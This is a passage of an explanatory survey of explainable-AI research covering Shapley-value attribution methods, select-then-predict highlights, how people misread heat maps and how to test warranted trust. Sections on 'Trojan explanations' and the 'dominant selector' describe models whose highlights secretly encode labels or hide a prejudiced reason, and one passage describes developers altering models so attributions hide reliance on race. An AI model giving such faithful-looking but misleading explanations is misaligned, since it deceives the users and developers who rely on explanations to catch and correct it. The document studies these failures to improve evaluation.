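The methods differ only in the second row. If x₁ is known to be 1, the marginal method still draws x₂ from all the data, so the output is still 1 in half of the cases. The conditional method uses only the cases where x₁ is 1. In those cases x₂ is also 1, so the output is always 1.

With two features there are two orders, so the credit for x₁ is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second:

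- Marginal: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0
- Conditional: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The rest of the 0.5 goes to x₂. The marginal method gives the permitted feature none of the total and the forbidden feature all of it, while the conditional method gives each half. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) worked through almost the same example with binary features in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

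The conditional method gives an unused feature less credit when its correlation with the used feature is weaker. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for models that are weighted sums of two features, each with an average of zero and the same spread. If such a model outputs x₂, and both features are 1, the conditional method gives the unused feature, x₁, credit equal to half the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8, x₁ gets 0.4 of the total credit of 1.

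### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal method is the right one. They distinguished an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Income and neighbourhood may influence each other in the world, but anyone can type in a different neighbourhood score and leave the income score alone. An explanation of the model should describe how the output changes when someone does this, and the marginal method measures this. The conditional method can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, also from 2019, had raised the same problem and proposed as a basic requirement that such a feature always receive zero credit.

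SHAP, the software that had made Shapley values popular, was based on a theory that called for the conditional method, but its code used the marginal method as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was correct and the theory was wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software by bringing it closer to the theory.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes that affect how a cancer drug works has little interest in any one model and should get an explanation that is "true to the data".

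They ran an experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value, then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a model of this kind a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. The test also changed each feature alone, whereas if a real applicant earned more, other entries on the form would probably change too.

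The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes caused the response. They then trained a model designed to use as few genes as possible. When several genes rise and fall together, such a model tends to pick one and ignore the others, even if one of them is a true cause. The conditional method divides the importance among them, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

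Chen and colleagues also found a way to be true to the data without giving up faithfulness. They trained a second kind of model, which itself spreads weight across related genes, and applied the marginal method to it. This worked about as well as the conditional method and took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation had taken six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world can often train a more suitable model and explain that one faithfully.

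In another example, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, yet the conditional method gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. This is reasonable as a statement about the data, since a person's BMI helps predict the model's output, but a reader who took it as an account of how the model works would be wrong. Chen and colleagues still saw a use for the conditional method because it can show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as race, that its developers left out.

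The marginal method has its own weakness: it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. For this reason, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) rejects the method and offers ways to calculate Shapley values from realistic inputs only.

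A dishonest developer could also exploit the weakness. Suppose a lender's model decides by race when an application looks realistic and by income when it does not. The marginal method mostly feeds the model unrealistic mixtures, so it would credit income. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered models in this way. Features such as race received no credit, although the models relied only on them for real cases. So the marginal method is not always faithful either, at least if faithfulness concerns the decisions a model makes about real people.

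Rozenfeld nevertheless calls the conditional method unsound and the marginal method's difficulties merely practical. He argues that the conditional method treats correlation as causation, in effect averaging a world in which x₁ causes x₂ with one in which x₂ causes x₁. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and rejects Shapley values as a measure of importance, because for some models they give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

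By 2026, the dispute had settled close to the position of Chen and colleagues. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal method, while the conditional method is suited to finding which features carry information about a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, and ask researchers to report which one they used. This advice is sensible, but a loan applicant who sees a bar chart of Shapley values is unlikely to know that there is more than one way to calculate them.

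### Which property to aim for

Neither kind of truth guarantees that an explanation will help anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including the marginal and conditional ones. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 judgements about whether cases were risky. One version scored best on a test of faithfulness that removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but participants found that version the most confusing. The conditional version raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but no version reliably made participants more accurate. The accuracy estimates were imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

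Researchers disagree about which property should come first. Agarwal and colleagues hold that faithfulness "cannot be compromised" in medicine, finance and law, because a doctor, for example, needs to see whether a prediction rests on sound medical grounds, especially when it is unexpected. They would put plausibility first for teaching and storytelling. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, also consider faithfulness essential in medicine, but warn that people without technical training may be unable to understand or use a faithful explanation. Their example is a simple weighted sum, whose weights describe it completely but may mean little to a non-expert.

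In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed that researchers also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They call this "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because, they argue, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest having a language model put the output of a technical method, such as a list of Shapley values, into plain words for non-experts. Since the model may leave things out or invent causes, they recommend checking its text against the original output.

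Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as accounts of its reasoning, which fits less well with the claim that faithfulness is a precondition. For instance, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check that evidence against the patient's records and the medical literature. For this purpose, the evidence has to be true and reasonably complete, but it does not have to be faithful, because it makes no difference to the doctor whether the evidence influenced the model. Faithfulness matters when someone has to make a decision about the model itself, such as whether to accept a prediction they cannot check, how to correct a fault, or whether to contest a refusal.

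Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for their proposal but have not yet tested it. They suggest experiments that compare people who receive self-explanations with people who receive none, measuring how accurate their decisions are, how long they take and how well their confidence matches their performance. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation heat map would do very well in such an experiment, even though it is unfaithful.

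## How an accurate explanation can be misread

An explanation can record exactly what a model did and still mislead the reader about it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) therefore argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that faithfulness is not enough. Their main example was a type of model whose highlights researchers had regarded as faithful by design.

### Select, then predict

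Most heat maps and highlights come from a method that somebody applies to a finished model. In a select-then-predict model, the highlight is a step in producing the output:

1. A selector reads the whole text and marks some of its words.
2. A predictor receives only the marked words, with the others blanked out, and produces the output from them.

The selector s takes the text x and produces the highlight h = s(x), a list with a 1 for every marked word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor p then produces the output p(h ⊙ x), where ⊙ blanks out each word that has a 0.

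For the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the selector might mark "acting" and "superb". The predictor then labels the review using only those two words, so researchers accepted such highlights as faithful. Ju and colleagues used a model of this kind for the same reason.

Highlights like these should be useful in practice if the selector only marks words and leaves the decision to the predictor. Someone contesting a decision could object that the model ignored an important word, or that the marked words don't support the output. A developer could tell whether an error arose because the selector marked the wrong words or because the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A person seeking advice could trust the output less if the marked words looked irrelevant. But the selector reads the whole text, and training does not guarantee that it will only mark words,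 because it rewards the two parts for correct outputs however they reach them.

### Trojan explanations

Suppose the selector determines the label itself, then marks a word near the beginning of every positive review and a word near the end of every negative one. The predictor can get the label from the mark's position, whatever the word is. The highlight is still faithful in the accepted sense, because the predictor received nothing else, but a reader who studies the marked word learns nothing about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a form its readers don't expect.

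The selector could also encode the label in ways other than position, such as passing on commas for one label and full stops for another. Or it could highlight informative words only in positive reviews, so that the predictor outputs "negative" whenever it receives nothing informative. A user who sees a meaningless highlight may then reject an output even though the selector had good evidence for it.

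*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector can create such a code by marking a single feature in each case, if the input fully determines the label and there are no more labels than features. A news classifier with four topics could mark the first word of an article for world news, the second for sport, the third for business and the fourth for science. Designers may also penalise long highlights during training to keep them readable, and a one-word code then gets the best possible score. The proof shows which solution scores best, but training may not find it.

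Jacovi and Goldberg tested three published designs to see whether trained models leave room for codes. Two of them, by Lei and colleagues (2016) and by Bastings and colleagues (2019), train the selector and the predictor together. The third, FRESH, trains them one after the other. For each model, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the model's output from the list of 1s and 0s alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on three of the six datasets.

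| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50 | 69.11 | Training failed | 54.23 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| News articles on four topics | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |

The pattern of the highlight contains information about the output, but this does not prove that the predictor uses it. Suppose critics tend to put praise early and complaints at the end. A selector that marked the most telling words would then mark early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones. The pattern would predict the output even if the predictor relied entirely on the words. One test would be to move the marked words to other positions and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded only that nothing in the design prevents a code.

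Their other test has a better comparison. They tried to predict the output from the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in each highlight, and then from the same counts for the full text. On IMDB, the highlight counts predicted the output of Lei and colleagues' model 57.83% of the time, compared with 51.22% for the full reviews, so the selection had made these surface features more informative. All three designs showed some increase, though in several cases it was only about one percentage point.

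### The dominant selector

A highlight can also look sensible while hiding the real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg invented this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, a select-then-predict model wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed", but its selector has learned from the training data that reviews mentioning Iran are usually negative. If the film had been about Hawaii, the output would have been "positive".

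The selector's training also rewarded it for imitating highlights made by people, who avoid giving a reason like "Iran", so it marks "disappointed" instead. This word is weaker evidence, since reviewers also write "not disappointed", but it becomes strong evidence if the selector passes it on only after choosing "negative".

Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. Of these 100 reviews, 20 also mention Iran, and 18 of those 20 are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only in those 20 reviews, "negative" is the correct label 90% of the time the predictor receives the word, instead of 60%, so the predictor learns to rely on it.

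A developer who saw the highlight would conclude that the model had overreacted to one gloomy word, and might add training examples of "not disappointed", which would leave the prejudice about Iran in place. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the model as having an incentive to "lie", but this can happen without any intention, because training rewarded both accurate labels and human-looking highlights, and this arrangement provides both.

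They didn't demonstrate a dominant selector in a trained model. Their other example is also fictional: two models label the same long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", so its selector must have made nearly all of the decision. The other highlights enough of the review to summarize it, which looks like a better basis for a decision. But its selector could have decided on the label first and then chosen a summary to match.

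Select-then-predict models also tend to be less accurate than models that read the whole text. On IMDB, Lei and colleagues' design made 22% more errors, Bastings and colleagues' made 13% more, and FRESH made 15% more. These increases are relative, so a 22% increase would raise an error rate of 10% to 12.2%. On other datasets, the results ranged from no increase to nearly three times as many errors. The underlying networks also differed, so these figures don't show which design is best. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this loss of accuracy with people, who can mark the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse. But people normally read the whole text and decide before they mark the words.

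### What readers assume about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg traced these failures to a gap in the definition of faithfulness. They borrowed a distinction between two parts of an explanation from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an outcome. Social attribution gives the behaviour a purpose by ascribing beliefs and goals to the person or system that produced it. An explanation can include both, as in "She drank the water because she was thirsty."

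People readily attribute purposes to things. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel found that viewers saw emotions and intentions in simple moving shapes. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation system always translates doctors as male may conclude that the system "believes" all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

Readers make the same kind of inference about a highlight. They may take it as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything the decision was based on, or as evidence, picked afterwards to support a decision already made. A select-then-predict model doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct. If the selection really comes first, the highlighted words can't be evidence for an earlier decision. But if the selector makes a hidden prediction before choosing the words, the order is predict, select, predict, and the words are no longer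 a neutral summary.

The 2021 definition has two parts. An explanation method is faithful if it gives accurate causal information about how the model reached its decision. It is also human-aligned if the model behaves as people who see the explanation assume it does. In a misaligned explanation, the causal information is accurate but readers misinterpret it.

Neural module networks are another example. They answer a question by connecting small, named networks, and a diagram of the connections is an exact record of the computation. But if a network named "count" does something else, the diagram will mislead anyone who reads the labels. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such diagrams are faithful but misaligned, although other researchers had called them unfaithful.

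This improves on the earlier definition, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on its audience. An engineer who built the network may know what "count" does, in which case the diagram is aligned for that engineer. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that alignment varies with the task and the use. They listed the claims that a reader might reasonably attach to a highlight, but they did this by argument, without asking any readers.

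### Predict, select, verify

Their repair puts the steps in the order a person would follow:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and makes the decision.
2. The selector marks some words.
3. The predictor runs again on the marked words alone, and the highlight counts only if the decision is the same.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, so a hidden code would serve no purpose. Selecting a highlight doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the decision is based on the full text. Readers who take the highlight as evidence for a decision already made are interpreting it correctly. The predictor must be able to handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, a language model originally trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on texts with random highlights.

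Verification shows that the marked words are enough to produce the decision, but not that they produced it in the full text. Suppose the predictor itself has learned the prejudice about Iran. Given the whole review, it outputs "negative", which it would not have done for a film about Hawaii. The selector marks "disappointed", and the predictor also outputs "negative" from that word alone. The highlight therefore passes the check, even though it leaves out "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not claim that the highlight covers all the evidence, but a reader who assumes that it does will be misled again.

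Many different highlights can pass the check for the same text, including uninformative ones such as "nice". To choose among them, Jacovi and Goldberg turned to a finding about human explanations, which usually answer the question "why this rather than that?" Thirst explains why somebody drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea. Their procedure asks the user for the alternative:

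1. The user names an output they would have expected instead, and marks the words they think support it.
2. The predictor runs on those words. If it doesn't give the expected output, the user has learned that it doesn't treat the words as evidence in that direction.
3. If it does, a search finds the smallest set of extra words that brings back the original output.

In one example, a model classified a news story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. The model answered correctly when given the story without its headline, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. A developer could act on that finding. For the review about Iran, the search might find "Iran", but it could equally find "disappointed". The published examples are hand-picked errors, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not test whether the procedure helps users.

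### Why plausibility should not be the goal

Jacovi and Goldberg reject requiring highlights to be plausible, which might be a simpler remedy because a Trojan highlight often looks strange. People explain things for many reasons, such as to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation. Someone who asks why a model produced an output wants to know how the model reached it, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even if it is.

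The difference matters most when the model is wrong. A system trained to give convincing explanations will also give convincing explanations of its mistakes, which makes them harder for users to notice. In the review about Iran, the selector's highlights hid the real reason because its training rewarded highlights that looked human. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". They would rather readers understand the steps and judge for themselves whether they make sense.

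A reader can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. "The model labelled this review negative because it mentions Iran" is clear, and it is valuable because it is implausible. Developers can still want models with sensible reasons. If a highlight reveals a bad reason, they can change the model and let the highlight change with it. The argument is weaker for the tutoring case in which Agarwal and colleagues put plausibility first, because the student there wants to understand the mathematics, not the model.

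### How people read coloured words

The failures Jacovi and Goldberg describe occur inside the model, but people may misread even an entirely accurate heat map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by asking people a question that the heat map had already answered.

Researchers showed 50 crowd workers 150 English sentences from reviews. Each word had a red background whose strength supposedly showed how important the word was to a model. Participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence to the model, from 1 to 7. There was no model, and the researchers used random colours so that the full range of strengths would be covered evenly. Random colours could also mark words that made no sense as reasons, which a real model may rely on too. If people read only the colours, nothing else about a word should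 affect its rating.

The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Several irrelevant properties also had an effect:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.
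- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than more neutral words of the same colour.

The last effect suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. The comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, explaining that they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Models can depend on punctuation, and the colour indicated that this one did, but the participant partly discounted that information.

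Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts, then with 60 people and importance scores from a real English model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length and the drift over time appeared in two. A word's position within the sentence affected the ratings only in the German study, so the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

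Replacing the coloured backgrounds with bars of equal width stopped word length from affecting the ratings. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings removed the drift over time but made word length distort the ratings in a different way. Most of the other effects remained under both formats.

In the follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw Shapley values from a real model. Word length again affected the ratings in both groups.

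Neighbouring words also affected how important people thought a word was. With random scores, if "New" was strongly coloured and "York" moderately so, people rated "York" as more important than its own colour justified. They rated it as less important if the strongly coloured neighbour was unrelated, as "since" is in "New York since". In the group that saw Shapley values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. Some of the effects were only just statistically significant. The study, which Jacovi and colleagues call a "proof of existence", therefore supports the conclusion that neighbours matter, but not predictions of how they will distort a particular heat map.

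These experiments show that irrelevant properties systematically shift people's ratings. They can't establish how many ratings were wrong, because no number from 1 to 7 is the correct rating for a shade of red. They also don't show that the shifts are large enough to change anyone's decisions or trust in a model.

The theory in Yang, Folke and Shafto's *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) would account for the red full stop. The researchers propose that, without an explanation, people expect an AI system to decide as they would. When people see a heat map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn and adjust their expectations according to how similar the two are. In an experiment with image classification, the theory closely matched participants' predictions of what the AI would do.

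### Numbers that look intelligent

Accurate information can also impress people who don't understand it. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), 96 students on an AI course and 83 crowd workers with no background in AI or programming watched videos of three robots. Each robot had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

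- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One only named each move, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed a set of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, a robot's learned estimates of how well each possible move would turn out. All three robots always made the move with the highest Q-value, so the numbers were an accurate account of how each robot chose its move. They didn't show why one move scored higher than another, and participants didn't know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move.

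Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The AI students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that named its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers to fix the robot if it failed. The crowd workers preferred the robot that named its moves to the one that gave numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite among the three. Some crowd workers took the obscurity of the numbers as a sign of greater intelligence. One wrote that they could not understand the robot's output and so "deemed it to be intelligent".

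Since the robots behaved identically, any difference in apparent intelligence came from the explanations. The design was limited, though, because participants had to rank the robots without ties, even if they saw little difference between them. They also only watched videos, so the study measured impressions and not reliance. The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one consisted of students at a single university.

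The robot that gave reasons was the most popular overall, although its explanations were the furthest from its actual workings. A text generator designed to describe the moves as a person might have if they had made them wrote those explanations. The Q-values, which determined every move, were the least popular. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about judging explanations by how well people like them.

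Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, use the same study to argue that explanations can create misplaced trust even when nobody intends to deceive. The researchers had not expected the numbers to make the robot seem cleverer. A company could deliberately use numbers in the same way to make its product seem clever.

Explanations in ordinary language can also be misread. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a reasoning trace had influenced later ones, and compared their answers with tests of how the model's text depended on each step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

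### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of these mistakes. People understand behaviour through a few kinds of cause, and they tend to fill in any kind that an explanation omits. The paper illustrates these kinds with a self-driving car crash. Dirt on the camera makes the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car goes too fast over a hidden bump, leaves the road and hits a wall.

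- Representation causes are the things that affect how the software represents the world, here the sign, the camera and the dirt.
- The internal representation is what the software takes to be the case, here a limit of 50 km/h.
- External causes affect the outcome but not the representation, like the bump.
- A contrast case is a situation in which things would have gone differently, for instance with a clean camera.

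An explanation that highlights words in the input doesn't show how the model interpreted them. If a model labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican", the reader has to guess why the word mattered. The model could be responding to a nationality, in which case replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" might change the output, or to a type of food, in which case replacing it with "fish" might. An explanation that names a concept inside the model doesn't show which part of the input triggered that concept. A reader who is told that a model classified a cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers will naturally look at the cat's face, although the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. In both cases, the explanation could be accurate while the reader's guess about what it leaves out is wrong.

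The paper also redefines success, so that an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. The 2021 definition required readers' assumptions to match the model's behaviour but didn't specify how to check the match. The new definition can be tested by showing readers more cases and seeing whether the model does something their understanding rules out. Asking readers to predict the model's outputs is one version of this test, although a failed prediction doesn't reveal which assumption was wrong.

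The value of a coherent understanding depends on which cases the reader sees. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, the permitted feature and the forbidden one always match, so a person who believed that the lender's model used income would never see an applicant who contradicted that belief. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide how long to search for contradictions before accepting an explanation, and they leave that decision to society or regulators. They also recommend letting readers question the model and try their own changes. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal the prejudice in one step, but the reader would have to think of trying it.

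## When trust in an AI system is warranted

A reader who interprets an explanation correctly still has to decide how far to rely on the model. Jacovi and Miller observed that research on explainable AI seldom defined the trust it was meant to increase. They adapted a simple account of trust between people to AI systems. In that account, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions.

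### Risk and contracts

Jacovi and Miller argue that trust requires risk. The user must believe that using the model could turn out badly for them. A loan officer who uses a model's credit scores takes a risk, because an applicant with a good score may still default. Someone who already knows the answer to a question risks nothing by hearing the model's answer. Jacovi and Miller therefore reject experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

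If trust requires perceiving a risk, a loan officer who thinks computers never make mistakes does not trust the model, however blindly they follow it. Most people would call this extreme over-trust. Following the model when it is wrong still counts as over-reliance, because over-reliance concerns only what the officer does.

Trust also requires a contract, which is the specific behaviour a person trusts a model to maintain, such as giving correct answers, keeping data private or not discriminating by race. Jacovi and Miller suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful contracts. Each contract applies in a particular context, because a model may classify medical samples well when they resemble its training data and badly when they do not. Jacovi and Miller quote a researcher who trusts his word processor with simple documents but is confident that it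 will crash on long ones.

For a given contract, they define the main terms as follows:

- **Trustworthiness:** a model is trustworthy to the contract if it is capable of keeping to it.
- **Trust:** a person trusts the model if they believe it is trustworthy to the contract and accept vulnerability to its actions.
- **Distrust:** a person distrusts the model if they believe it is not trustworthy to the contract and therefore refuse that vulnerability. Someone with no opinion neither trusts nor distrusts it.
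- **Warranted trust:** trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This is the case if changing the model's ability to keep to the contract could change the person's trust.

Trusting a model because it has a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the model is accurate. A company with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and good designers, so accurate models often have polished interfaces. But if the company replaced the model with a worse one and kept the interface, the user's trust would stay the same. Trust based on the model's past correct predictions is warranted, because worse predictions would reduce it.

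### Trust from results and trust from reasoning

Jacovi and Miller distinguish two ways a model's real ability can lead people to trust it. One is extrinsic trust, which comes from seeing results, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For a model, the results may be test scores or performance in use. A user may also rely on the opinion of an expert who has examined the model.

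Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Ideally, only a model that can keep to the contract would pass the evaluation. The newsgroup classifier's test score was a poor guide to its accuracy on web pages. Different contracts also need different tests. Overall accuracy, for instance, does not show whether a model works equally well for people of different races.

Intrinsic trust comes from seeing the reasoning, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respected studies. It has two conditions:

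1. The user understands the model's true reasoning.
2. That reasoning matches what the user already thinks good reasoning for the task is like.

The user's expectations can be modest. A patient does not need to understand the studies a doctor relies on, as long as they know that the studies are respected and support the diagnosis. Similarly, a user may have no theory of how to judge a text but be sure that the number of commas should not matter.

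A faithful explanation helps with the first condition, but the user sees only the explanation, not the model's reasoning. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, points out that a tool for explaining a model could also be biased or miss important steps. Checking it with a second tool would raise the same doubt about the second tool. In practice, someone has to test the tool and the user has to believe them, so intrinsic trust in a model usually depends on extrinsic trust in the explanation method.

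The second condition causes problems when the user's expectations are wrong. In the earlier example, a model recommends antibiotics for a cold on the grounds that they kill cold viruses. A patient who believes this would understand the model's true reasoning and approve of it, but the advice is bad. Jacovi and Miller could reply that they count an expectation as relevant only if it is useful for upholding the contract. That is reasonable, but the patient cannot tell which of their own beliefs meet this standard.

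The same case shows a flaw in the definition of warranted trust. Suppose the developers correct the model so that it advises rest and explains that antibiotics do not work on viruses. The patient, who believes that they do, trusts it less. The change in the model's ability changed the patient's trust, so the original trust was warranted if the definition is read literally. The definition should also require trust to rise and fall with ability, as Jacovi and Miller presumably intended.

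### How a faithful explanation can mislead people about a model's ability

Jacovi and Miller's definitions suggest several ways a faithful explanation can produce unwarranted trust or over-trust, though the two did not set out to list them.

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Jacovi and Miller state that explaining a model does not by itself produce intrinsic trust. One can infer from their interface example that it may produce unwarranted trust instead, since an explanation, like an interface, can make a product look well made. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, people rated a system as more reliable and competent when it gave an explanation. Their trust did not differ significantly between pictures, sets of rules and ordinary language. This supports the idea that having an explanation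 matters more than its form, but the system may have deserved the higher ratings.

Users may also lack the knowledge to judge the reasoning. Jacovi and Miller say this is why a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust from even a simple decision tree for a specialist task. They do not say what the layperson does instead. The person might trust a medical decision tree anyway because its rules mention the right sort of measurements. If so, replacing the thresholds in those rules with bad ones would not change the person's trust.

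Users may also extend trust from one contract to another. Jacovi and Miller warn that people may assume a contract that the developer never meant the model to keep, and they call the resulting trust unwarranted. Explanations may encourage this assumption, though this is again an inference. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that the model refused them because of low income and missed payments. The applicant may conclude that the model treats all races equally, since race was not among the reasons. But discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so the explanation of a single refusal cannot rule it out.

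Finally, an explanation can be accurate without bearing on the contract. Jacovi and Miller say that information about a model's reasoning can be accurate and easy to understand, yet irrelevant to what the user wants to know. For example, a heat map might correctly show a patient with dark skin that a melanoma model looked at the edge of their mole. If the developers trained the model almost entirely on images of light skin, the patient most needs to know how often the model is right for people like them, which the heat map does not show. The map might still increase the patient's trust, but that is an inference that needs testing with people.

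### Changing the model to test the trust

Jacovi and Miller propose a three-step test for warranted trust:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change the model's real ability, for instance by handicapping it or improving its predictions.
3. Measure their trust again.

The amount by which trust changes when a model becomes less accurate indicates how much of that trust is warranted. In an invented example, a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Three loan officers use it for a month and then estimate how many of the next 100 predictions will be right. Researchers then add errors until the model is right in only 50 of 100 cases. The officers use it for another month and estimate again.

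| Officer | Estimate when the model gets 80 right | Estimate when it gets 50 right | Change in trust | Trust above real ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0, then 30 |
| Clara | 95 | 65 | 30 | 15, then 15 |

Anna's trust is warranted and at the right level. Ben trusts the model because of its interface, so his trust is unwarranted, even though his first estimate is exactly right by luck. Clara follows the model's results as closely as Anna does, so her trust is just as warranted under the test, but she always expects 15 more correct predictions than she will get.

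The officers need a chance to notice the added errors before the researchers ask for a second estimate. Otherwise, their answers would not change, but only because they had no new information. A comparison group whose model stayed the same would show how much estimates drift even when the model does not get worse. The size of the change also matters, because the definition requires only that some change in ability could "theoretically" affect trust, and even Ben would probably notice a model that was always wrong. The test therefore shows only how trust responds over the range of abilities the researchers tried.

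To find out whether explanations help, researchers could give them to half of the officers. A good explanation would lower trust in the weak model without lowering it in the strong one. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), Miller, who co-wrote the trust paper, argues that such experiments must vary how trustworthy the model is. If nobody knows how much trust the model deserves, a rise in trust doesn't show whether the explanation helped. The experiment with wolves and huskies does not meet this requirement.

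Miller also requires participants to have something to lose, such as a bonus payment. They must be able to choose whether to rely on the model, so that they demonstrate trust rather than report it. In one design he recommends, participants get to know two systems of different quality and then choose which one will do each new task, without seeing either system's answer first.

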